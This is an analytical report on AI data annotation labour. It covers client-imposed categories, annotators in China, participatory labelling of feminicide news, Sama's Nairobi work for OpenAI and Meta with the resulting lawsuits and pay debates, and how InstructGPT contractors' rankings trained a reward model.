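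The annotator objected that dry grass and gravel were easy to tell apart in summer, when the grass was drier, but that the images covered all seasons. The distinction also seemed pointless where there was a fence, because the car would keep at least 30 centimetres away from it and never reach the ground behind. The annotator's superiors dismissed the objection as laziness. Annotators still had to apply the client's distinction, even where the difference was barely visible in the image. Corrections like these did not count towards the daily target, so annotators spent their own time making up for the gap in the guideline.

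The objection about the fence is weaker than it looks, because a model learns what gravel looks like from every patch in its training images, and labelling gravel "grass" whenever it lies behind a fence would give the model contradictory examples. But if people cannot see the difference outside summer, many of the new labels will be guesses, and the client should have wanted to know that. Nobody with the power to change the rule seems to have considered the objection, which was a bigger problem than the client having the last word.

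### Where annotators use their own judgement

One potential client of the Buenos Aires company gave annotators unusual freedom. It sent video of a petrol station and asked them to count the vehicles and invent the categories. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They argued about whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category.

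The freedom to invent categories made the team uneasy. Nati, a quality analyst, said they tried to guess what the client would value most. Miceli and colleagues take this as further support for their view, since the client influenced the categories without giving instructions. That is plausible, especially as the team was competing for a contract. But if obeying instructions and inventing categories both count as evidence of imposition, it is hard to imagine what evidence would count against it.

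Another of their cases fits the argument less well. A client asked the Sofia company to label faces by sex, age group and ethnicity, with a choice of "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". The list had no category for people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from. The client imposed these categories, but its brief instructions did not explain how to recognise a Latino face, or how to tell from a phone picture whether somebody was over 65. Ali, who managed the project, zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes and said that everything was clear. The annotators' own ideas about age and ethnicity must have determined many of the labels.

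The annotators at Chandra also had a lot to decide when they labelled the shop footage. The client asked what each shopper had taken, but only the annotators watching the footage could answer. *Reimagining Data Work* cites research showing that annotators' identities and cultural backgrounds influence how they label.

Miceli and colleagues chose their companies partly because clear hierarchies would make it easier to trace decisions, and because they expected power struggles to be more visible among workers from vulnerable groups. These are sensible reasons for a first study, but choosing companies this way makes hierarchy more likely to look decisive. Many of the Sofia interviews were in English, which some annotators spoke poorly, and the researchers admit that people simplified their answers. An annotator who said "It's easy" may have done so partly because of a limited vocabulary.

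There is strong evidence that clients usually choose the categories and win disputes about them. The evidence is much weaker on whether clients influence an annotator's choice of label for a particular image more than the annotator's own views do, because Miceli and colleagues did not compare the labels themselves. A better test would be to give several groups of annotators the same images with different instructions, and measure whether the labels varied more between instructions or between people.

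### Careful work in inland China

In *Annotating with care, for care*, Guanqin He (2026) disputes the idea that annotation is mindless clicking. Zhang Na, an annotator in a rural county in north-western China, was labelling map data for self-driving cars and recognised a road sign minutes from Zhang's home town. A mistake could send a neighbour the wrong way. Zhang now checks traffic rules and roadworks when out walking. Guanqin He sees this attention to consequences as a form of care, which employers undervalue as they do other work associated with women. More than 70% of the annotators in the county were women from nearby villages.

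A short essay about a few workers cannot show how common such diligence is. Zhang could recognise the road, but many outsourced annotators lack this kind of knowledge. Annotators at Veera and Chandra, for example, often had to identify unfamiliar foreign products. Zhang's colleagues cared about the answer, but that gave them no power over the work. One of them had to label sexually explicit audio while pregnant, felt sick, and went on low-paid leave because few other tasks were available.

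Chinese companies are more likely than American ones to have annotators who know the places and language in the data, because they mostly keep the work in China. For *Global data empires*, Wu, Muldoon and Xia (2025) visited 11 Chinese sites between 2019 and 2024 and interviewed 192 people, 102 of them annotators or their supervisors. Their account of the American industry comes from earlier research.

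| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Supports chips and computing, but leaves annotation to companies | Subsidises annotation centres and regulates the work |
| Where companies send the work | Platforms and annotation companies, often in poorer countries | Their own offices and inland provinces |
| Main reasons | Cheaper labour and weaker labour laws | Secrecy, limits on exporting data, and jobs for poorer regions |

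Chinese technology companies run "data labelling bases" with local governments or other local partners. A base typically has 50 to 100 workers and serves a single company. Annotators earn 1,500 yuan a month (about $209) plus a bonus for each completed task. Local governments charge no rent for at least three years, then provide further subsidies. At one base in Guizhou province, in a community built to rehouse poor families, officials asked the company to favour women with little education, middle-aged people and divorcees.

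It is not clear who employs these annotators, which matters to anyone with a complaint about pay or hours. Wu and colleagues write in one place that the local partner employs them, and in another that the technology company hires them directly. Even at the bases, the work may not be steady. An essay by one of Xia's fellow researchers on the news site Sixth Tone describes people rushing to their computers to claim newly posted tasks.

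Larger Chinese "data labelling factories" employ 500 to 1,000 people and, like the Indian centres, work for several clients at once. A factory in Chongqing had four free floors of a skyscraper. Its recruiters looked at national exam grades in mathematics for mathematical tasks and preferred language or literature graduates for writing dialogue. These criteria test ability more specifically than requiring every applicant to have an engineering degree. Not all Chinese factories were so selective, and another was staffed entirely by vocational students on internships.

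Companies pay more for a base mainly to protect secrets, because the data a company labels can reveal what it will build next. Wu and colleagues add that working for one company improves communication and quality. They cite a firm that reported 97% to 98% accuracy at its own bases, well above the accuracy of most of its contractors. But the Indian companies in *Whose AI Dream?* also reported about 98% after their checks, and Chandra claimed 99.5%. These figures do not show which system is better, because each company measured its own work and the tasks differed.

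China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to write clear and specific annotation guidelines and train their annotators. These requirements could have prevented the trouble over the grass, where the guideline was incomplete, but they would not have helped the annotator challenge the distinction, because the developer still writes the guidelines.

### Letting people change the categories

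*Reimagining Data Work* describes an attempt to let annotators help decide what labels mean. The researchers wanted a dataset of news stories about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender, with labels for harmful and responsible reporting. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, many of them activists or journalists. The researchers drafted the first list of categories from existing media guidelines and asked participants to change it.

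One discussion concerned a Cuban report on the killing of a 17-year-old, in which a participant had marked the phrase "several machete blows" as sensationalism. Another participant pointed out that such details appear more often when the crime happens in a poor community, and make the people there seem unusually violent. A third explained that a *batey*, where the victim lived, is a typically poor Caribbean settlement. The first participant then proposed widening the category for "othering", which covers language that presents a group as alien. The researchers revised it, so the annotators changed the rule, unlike in the dispute over grass.

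Agreement was harder to reach across languages. The English example "passionate outburst" became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase that has historically been used to excuse men who kill women. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. The researchers stopped trying to make one list for everybody and held separate workshops in Spanish and English. They now aim for "tactical consensus", an agreement that is good enough for a particular purpose and setting. Even that was difficult to reach in the English group, whose members came from places as different as Nepal and Kenya.

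The first workshop was unpaid. Later participants received $60, or $100 if they led a discussion group. Afterwards, 28 people labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 readings. They received $40, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled at least five articles. The researchers did not want to reward people purely for volume, but these tiers amounted to a loose piece rate. The researchers also set the amounts without consulting participants, partly because their budget left little to negotiate.

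The researchers estimate that a task a small team could define and outsource in a week may take months this way. Splitting the workshops by language doubled the organising, and the researchers were still discussing whether they could manage a second workshop in Portuguese. Some projects at the Indian centres produced more than 50,000 annotations a day. Labelling an article with many overlapping labels takes far longer than labelling a road sign, but the difference in difficulty would not fully explain the gap in output. The participants also shared feminist commitments, which made agreement easier than it would be among strangers. The researchers have not yet shown that a model trained on the resulting labels works better.

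The whole process is therefore unlikely to scale, but the discussion of categories might. A client could pay a small group to argue over a hundred difficult examples and revise the guideline before ordering the other 50,000 labels. The extra cost would be easiest to justify for categories such as ethnicity or victim-blaming, where the people described have a stake in the wording. Categories such as gravel would need less discussion. Annotation companies could hold these discussions during benchmarking, which clients now use mainly to find out how fast annotators can label a new dataset. Annotators are usually the first people to look closely at the data at that stage.

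## Sama in Nairobi: low pay, harmful material and the case for outsourced jobs

Sama is an annotation company based in San Francisco, with annotators in Kenya, Uganda and India. It markets itself as an "ethical AI" company and claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Former workers in Nairobi have sued it, alleging that it underpaid them, damaged their mental health and, in some cases, trafficked them. Both sides have serious evidence, but much of it concerns different jobs. Economists studied Sama's ordinary annotation work, such as tagging images. The psychiatric evidence comes from people who moderated Facebook posts for Meta. Sama's best-known project, a few months of labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI, was separate from both.

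### Labelling text for OpenAI

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an account of the OpenAI project for TIME magazine, is based on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four Sama employees. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, had been trained on text scraped from the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI wanted labelled examples of such text to train a second program, which could block toxic answers before users saw them and help clean the training data of later models. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers contributed to a detector that it built into ChatGPT.

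From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Around three dozen workers read and labelled them in three teams, which covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three employees told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker has nearly eight minutes per passage at 70 a shift but only about two at 250, which is too little to read the longest ones properly.

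The payment figures give a rough check on the two labelling rates. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour and valued the whole partnership at about $150,000, which is enough for 12,000 hours. In that time, workers would have labelled about 93,000 passages at Sama's rate, or 200,000 to 330,000 at the rate the employees described. Sama's rate fits "tens of thousands" of passages better, but the employees' rate could also fit if several people labelled each passage, as is common in annotation.

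Most of the workers were junior labellers, called agents, who earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. The senior labellers who checked their answers could earn up to $2. Sama gave Perrigo a range of $1.46 to $3.74 but declined to say which jobs paid the higher amounts. An agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. The bonus made up nearly 30% of an agent's pay before commission, so anyone who moved to gentler work would have taken a large pay cut.

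All four employees said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene from a passage about sexual abuse. They were entitled to counselling, but described the sessions as rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to keep working. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse material without penalty. However, OpenAI chose the passages and knew what was in them. It could have put a limit on daily exposure in the contract and checked that Sama kept to it.

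The work also raised the question of who decides what a label means. One employee was labelling an explicit story that began with a rape, after which the victim seemed to take part willingly. The employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

### Why the contracts ended

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a different OpenAI project, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. According to a billing document, some fell into OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images in that category and did not open them.

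Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labelling, eight months early. The company blamed the image project, but managers told employees the reason was TIME's investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published on February 14. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that they would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing supports what employees were told, but the illegal images would have been reason enough to stop, and both may have influenced the decision.

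Not all the workers welcomed the change. One employee recalled that when managers said they no longer wanted to expose staff to harmful material, the team answered that the work fed their families. Most moved to other projects without the bonus, and some lost their jobs.

### Moderating Facebook

Sama's work for Meta, Facebook's owner, was larger and lasted longer. Moderators in Nairobi reviewed posts, including many pictures and videos, and decided whether they broke Facebook's rules. The work was mainly meant to keep the site usable rather than to build a dataset, though social media companies also use labelled posts to train programs that detect hate speech. The last contract was worth $3.9 million, and Perrigo reports pay as low as $1.50 an hour.

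Moderators worked at a much faster pace than workers on the OpenAI project. They at first had 70 seconds to review an item, find any violation and apply a label, and managers later cut this to 50 seconds, according to *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026). The article, written for the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, drew on medical reports and other court documents.

Some moderators say they did not know what they were applying for. Daniel Motaung moved from South Africa in 2019 to work for Sama. His lawyers claim that the job advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and gave no warning of disturbing content, according to a case profile by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, quotes a Kenyan moderator who watched a video of a massacre on the first day but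 stayed for fear of losing the new job.

### What the psychiatric reports can prove

Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined 140 of the former moderators about a year after they had stopped the work. In *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, Stockwell (2024) reported for CNN that more than 140 had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or other conditions, so nearly everyone Kanyanya examined must have received a diagnosis. The moderators' lawyers filed the reports in court on December 4, 2024.

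According to Odongo, 81% of those examined had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines. Others had generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Kanyanya concluded that moderating Facebook was the primary cause. Odongo does not name the interview or questionnaire used to make these diagnoses, so the severity figures are hard to compare with those from other studies.

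The reports are good evidence that these people were ill, and some of the symptoms seem linked to the job. Four moderators developed an aversion to clusters of small holes after seeing holes in decomposing bodies on screen. The standard American psychiatric manual also accepts a diagnosis of PTSD from pictures and video when people see them as part of their work, though it generally excludes this kind of exposure.

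It is harder to tell how much of the illness the job caused. The people Kanyanya examined were suing for damages, and may have been sicker than colleagues who did not sue. They also had a financial reason to attribute their symptoms to Sama, even if they were honest. Nobody seems to have assessed them before they started the job. By the time of the examination they had also lost their jobs, and many of the migrants had lost their work permits, which could itself cause anxiety or depression.

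No published study has compared the moderators with Sama annotators who had labelled harmless images and then lost their jobs, which would separate the effect of the material from the effect of unemployment. A civil court does not need such a study, because it has to decide whether the work probably harmed each claimant, and a detailed personal history may be more useful for that than a percentage. But the 81% figure is weak evidence of how common PTSD is among moderators in general. It is even weaker evidence about the OpenAI team, who read text for a few months and whom Kanyanya's reports did not cover.

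### What the Kenyan courts have decided

The lawsuits have established that workers can sue Meta in Kenya. As of November 2026, no court had made a final ruling on whether Meta or Sama broke the law. Nothias follows three of the cases in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Former annotators filed a fourth case in 2026.

| Case | Decided so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Motaung against Sama and Meta (labour court, 2022) | Kenyan courts can hear the claims against Meta | Whether there was trafficking, union-busting or unlawful treatment |
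| About 185 moderators against Meta, Sama and Majorel (labour court, 2023) | Kenyan courts can hear the claims against Meta | Who employed the moderators, whether the dismissals were lawful, and whether the work made them ill |
| Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute against Meta (High Court, 2022) | Kenyan courts can hear the claims | Whether Meta is liable for violence that its site allegedly fuelled |
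| 30 former Sama workers against Meta and Sama (labour court, 2026) | No reported ruling | All the claims |

Motaung sued in May 2022. Meta argued that it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland, did no business in Kenya and had never employed him. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case, partly because it sold advertising to Kenyans. In January 2024 Gakeri allowed Motaung to serve the court papers abroad.

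The second case began after Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop moderating content. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that 43 moderators sued that March and that the group later grew to about 185. They claimed that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

A trial court still has to decide who employed the moderators, although people sometimes cite an early ruling in this case as proof that Meta was their "true employer". A labour court judge took that view, partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's own software. In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological care. These rulings were preliminary, and according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*, the appeal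 judges set aside Ongaya's orders on working conditions because they amounted to a final decision before any trial.

The two sides tried mediation in August 2023, but it failed. In Tech Policy Press, an interviewee accused Sama and Meta of violating court orders to keep paying salaries. But in December 2023, the labour court refused the moderators' request to hold Meta in contempt. On September 20, 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled on Meta's appeals in both labour cases and let both go ahead against Meta (Kenya Law, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*, 2024).

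News reports of the sums claimed are unreliable. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts the 185 moderators' claim at $1.6 billion, but Nothias gives 1.6 billion as the fund sought for victims in the Ethiopian case. In The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, the migrant moderators ask for 140 million shillings each. Even if all 185 claimed that much, the total would be about $200 million.

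The Ethiopian case concerns hate speech rather than working conditions, but Sama's office also mattered to it. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook was having its content reviewed in Nairobi when the petitioners sued. The court scheduled a hearing for November 12, 2026, on whether the petitioners could add new evidence.

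The 2026 case is the most relevant to AI data because the workers were annotating for Meta after Sama had left moderation. In 2023 Sama had said it would concentrate on "computer vision", meaning labelling images and video. Muthoni reports that one of the 30 workers, known in court as MAE, alleges that every item on the first day of a new assignment was sexual. MAE says the only response to protesting was a non-disclosure agreement to sign. Later tasks included footage from Meta's smart glasses, some of which allegedly showed gunfights and strangling. If these claims are true, leaving moderation did not keep harmful material out of Sama's offices, because raw video for training AI can contain the same things.

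These claims are untested, and some of the figures are inconsistent. The workers reportedly want 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, but 30 people at 100 million each would total 3 billion. Odongo attributes the 3.6 billion claim to almost 190 moderators and seems to have merged two lawsuits. Meta, Sama and Majorel denied the 185 moderators' claims and said professionals had looked after the moderators' mental health.

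### The case for the jobs

Sama's defenders can cite stronger evidence of social benefits than most companies can. For *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a randomised trial with 1,115 applicants to Sama's training programme. The programme was for young people from low-income areas who had finished secondary school and spoke English but had little or no formal work experience. About 60% were unemployed at the start of the trial.

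The researchers randomly divided the applicants into three groups. A control group of 281 got nothing, and 286 people got ten days of training in digital work. Another 548 got the training and a referral for a job at Sama, though they still had to pass its interviews. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups are much more likely to come from the programme than from ambition or talent.

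About two and a half years later, the control group earned an average of 13,440 shillings a month, including those who earned nothing. The referral group earned 4,973 shillings (37%) more. Unemployment was 30% in the control group and about 10 percentage points lower in the referral group. Only half of those referred ever worked at Sama, so if the whole gain came through Sama jobs, the people who got those jobs gained about twice the group's average.

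Women in the referral group earned 60% more than women in the control group, and men earned 26% more than their counterparts. The referral group also saved more and rated their lives about half a point higher on a ten-point scale. The income gap was wider among the fifth of the sample interviewed after Covid restrictions began in March 2020. The control group's income fell steeply, while Sama's annotators could work from home and the referral group's income held up.

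Sama's benefit to these applicants came mainly from hiring them, because training alone did little. Sixteen months after joining, people in the training-only group were doing slightly worse than the control group, perhaps because they were holding out for technology jobs that did not come. Only the men eventually recovered.

Much of the extra income came from working more. The referral group worked 22% more hours a week on average, so earnings per hour rose by only about 12%. The gain was still real, since these applicants had been short of paid work. But these figures suggest that Sama's main advantage over other Nairobi employers was steady work rather than an unusually high hourly wage.

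The trial has few serious weaknesses. The referral group was much harder to reach than the control group for the first follow-up survey, but about 85% of each group answered the second. The main limit is that the trial provides strong evidence about ordinary annotation jobs at Sama but almost none about whether it is safe to read descriptions of child abuse all day. Atkin and colleagues describe jobs in tagging images, classifying data and building datasets for clients such as Google and Walmart, and they do not mention moderation. They measured life satisfaction but not PTSD, and their surveys ended before the OpenAI project began.

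### Better off and still underpaid

Both sides compare the worker's pay with something else, and the choice does much to determine the answer.

| Pay compared with | Figures | Helps |
|---|---|---|
| What similar applicants earned without a referral | 37% more for the referral group | Sama |
| The "formal minimum wage" in Kenya | About 2.5 times as much | Sama |
| The minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist | $1.32 an hour against $1.52 | Critics |
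| What OpenAI paid Sama | $1.32 to $2 an hour out of $12.50 | Critics |
| What moderators in richer countries reportedly earned | $2.20 an hour against $18 to $20 | Critics |

The two minimum wages don't necessarily conflict, because Kenya's minimum varies by job and place. Atkin and colleagues put average pay at Sama at $301 a month including benefits, which they call 2.5 times the minimum, so they must have used a rate of about $120 a month. Entry-level staff typically worked 22 nine-hour shifts a month, so $301 comes to $1.52 an hour, the same as the receptionist's minimum in Perrigo's article. The critics' comparison is also slightly unfair, because the $1.32 an hour that agents on the OpenAI project took home was after tax, while legal minimums normally apply before tax.

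The trial compares a Sama job with a Nairobi applicant's other options, which were often poor. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to take the job, or for a government deciding whether to let Sama operate there. But a company can improve on poor alternatives and still keep most of the benefit. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called such arrangements mutually advantageous exploitation, in which the worker gains from the deal but gets an unfairly small share because they are in no position to refuse.

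Sama's best argument against higher pay is that it would drive clients elsewhere. This is a serious objection for cheap, routine labelling, which people in many countries can do, but it is less convincing for the OpenAI project. Raising an agent's take-home pay from $1.32 to $2 an hour would have added 68 cents, plus tax, to the project's hourly rate of $12.50, an increase of a little over 5% before tax. Over 12,000 hours, that is about $8,000. OpenAI was in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion when Perrigo's article appeared, and is unlikely to have abandoned a safety filter over that amount.

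The comparison with American pay is weaker as an argument about wages, because rent and food cost far less in Nairobi. Odongo's figures are also inconsistent, since the article gives both $2.20 an hour and 21,000 shillings a month, which would be less than a dollar an hour for full-time work. But the comparison works for medical care, because a video of a murder is just as disturbing in Nairobi. The moderators there reportedly had health cover of around 50,000 shillings each, or less than $400, which would not pay for much psychiatric treatment.

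Safety should be judged separately from pay. A moderator may earn 37% more than a neighbour, but that does not excuse giving them no warning, no limit on exposure and no time to recover. Workers who know the risks may reasonably accept some of them for extra money, as several on the OpenAI team apparently did. Choice is a much weaker justification when someone applied to be a call centre agent, and weaker still when a migrant's right to stay in Kenya depended on the job.

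### Where the work went

Sama's decision to leave moderation eliminated about 200 jobs in Nairobi. Meta moved the work to Majorel, also in Nairobi. In the student policy report *Wellbeing in Crisis*, Heyworth names Ghana's capital, Accra, alongside Nairobi as a key location for Meta's outsourcing. The text work for OpenAI is harder to trace because OpenAI does not name its outsourcing companies.

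Other suppliers left Kenya altogether, including Scale AI, an American annotation company that closed its Remotasks platform to Kenyan workers in March 2024. Sama later lost its remaining work for Meta. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to keep the contract. MAE, whose job ended that April, claims in court that the redundancies were meant to frustrate workers' complaints. The loss of this one client removed more than five times as many jobs as the end of moderation had.

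These departures partly strengthen the argument for the jobs, because people who lose a steady income are clearly worse off, but they also show how little security the jobs offered. Workers can lose their jobs for complaining, and a supplier can lose its client if it raises its standards. Governments face a similar risk, and Gathimba argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect taken Meta's side.

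Moderators formed a union in 2023, but it has little power over a client that can move the work from Nairobi to Accra. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations of the companies involved and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the organisation's complaint that workers are left pursuing a contractor while the company that benefits stays out of reach. If Kenyan courts hold Meta liable as an employer, changing contractors would no longer shield it from claims by people who had worked in Nairobi. Meta could still send the next contract to another country, where workers would have the same protection only if the courts followed Kenya's example.

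## The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI to write sample answers and rank its models' outputs. They were a separate group from Sama's workers in Nairobi, who labelled text that the models should not produce. OpenAI used the contractors' answers and rankings to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which it described in March 2022. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained with nearly the same method.

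GPT-3 needed this training because it had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a hand-picked example. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

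### From rankings to a score

The contractors first wrote answers to prompts, the requests that users type. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient use of their time, because ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

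The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Nobody told it what score an answer deserved. It only had to score the preferred answer in each pair higher than the rejected one, and training reduced this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the score of the preferred answer and $r_l$ is the score of the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference $r_w - r_l$ into the estimated probability that a contractor would prefer the answer scored $r_w$. The researchers averaged the loss over all the pairs in a ranking.

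Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. If the contractor preferred A, the gap is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the contractor preferred B, the gap is −1, $\sigma(-1)$ is about 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. Training then pushes B's score up and A's down, harder than it would have if the model had scored the preferred answer higher.

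The gap can also reflect disagreement among contractors. If seven of ten contractors preferred A, the average loss would be lowest when $\sigma$ of the gap equals 0.7, which means a gap of about 0.85. But to save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor rank each set of answers, so the reward model could learn about disagreement only from patterns across similar prompts.

In the last stage, InstructGPT learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version that had imitated the contractors. Minority preferences mostly disappear here, because an answer that 70% of people prefer gets the higher score every time.

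The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Who the contractors were

Applicants had to pass a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, looking for roughly 75% agreement, and graded the replies out of 7, looking for an average of 6. The test therefore favoured people who already shared the researchers' judgement. The researchers also asked applicants which cultural groups and topics they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, because the law did not let OpenAI hire by demographic group.

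Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of those who gave a nationality, about four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American (22%, 22% and 17%). The other seven each came from a different country. Three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. About 90% agreed that the pay was fair, though fewer than half the team answered and the survey came from their client.

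The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ignoring ties, chance agreement would be 50%, which gives a kappa of only about 0.45. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group agreed slightly more often (77.3%), so the screening does not seem to have inflated agreement. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did, which is good evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 people. Because both groups came through Upwork and Scale AI, the result is weak evidence about the preferences of people those companies would not have supplied.

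Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the contractors were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" who would use the models or be affected by them. They suggested giving more weight to a minority group's preferences when the text mainly affects that group.

### Researchers, contractors and customers

Contractors wrote most of the early prompts, but OpenAI's customers supplied most of the later ones by typing them into a web page for trying out the models.

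| Stage | Training prompts | From contractors | From customers | Contractors' task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | 12,725 | 89% | 11% | Write an answer |
| Training the reward model | 33,207 | 20% | 80% | Rank four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0% | 100% | None |

The 89% figure overstates how many prompts the contractors wrote, because the researchers built several training examples from some of the contractors' instructions. The customers were an unusual group, since for most of the project they came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. At least 96% of the data was in English.

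The researchers had the most control over what counted as a good answer. They wrote the instructions, revised them as the project went on, and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, they told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because those were the qualities they "really care about". Given the same two answers, a contractor following the instructions could therefore prefer one when producing training data and the other in the final evaluations.

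The instructions may also have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, so the contractors favoured hedged answers and the reward model learned to score them highly.

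The contractors still had to make many judgments themselves, because no instructions could cover tens of thousands of different prompts. They also had to guess what a user wanted from the prompt alone.

### How much annotators' backgrounds matter

The team's narrowness would matter less if people from other backgrounds ranked answers similarly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people from 75 countries, who earned £9 an hour. Participants talked to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

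The models' ranking changed with the raters' location. Palm-2 dropped four places among Americans, while mistral-7b rose seven places among raters in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced unstable rankings. Raters also chose their own subjects, so differences in ratings may partly reflect differences in questions. But people disagreed even when they had asked the same thing, such as whether God exists.

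Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 made poor choices more often than groups of 100. When the group was 100 White Americans, the average American fared at least as well as with a representative group, but non-White participants fared worse. Even when people chose among four models, the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice.

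The effect of raters' backgrounds is easier to isolate when everyone judges the same material. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers on gender-related subjects from one shared set. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

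These differences are probably smaller than they sound, because this type of statistical model normally gives changes in odds rather than probability. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating an answer above some level of toxicity, 18% lower odds would give a man a 45% chance. The study tested four traits (gender, age, politics and ethnicity) against five qualities of an answer, and found a clear effect in only 7 of the 20 combinations. Politics and ethnicity, for example, had no clear effect on toxicity ratings. People of the same gender also disagreed a great deal about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 among both women and men.

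Some apparent effects of background may come from a few unusual annotators. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of comments that annotators had rated for hatefulness, toxicity or offensiveness. They gave each annotator a personal baseline, so that one harsh 60-year-old would not be mistaken for evidence that 60-year-olds in general rate harshly. In two of the datasets, with 262 and 1,385 annotators, no trait had a clear effect by itself. Earlier researchers had found such effects in the smaller dataset, and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also reports a notable signal for age and occupation in it. Maurer and colleagues' method deliberately shrinks small effects towards zero, so their results do not rule such effects out.

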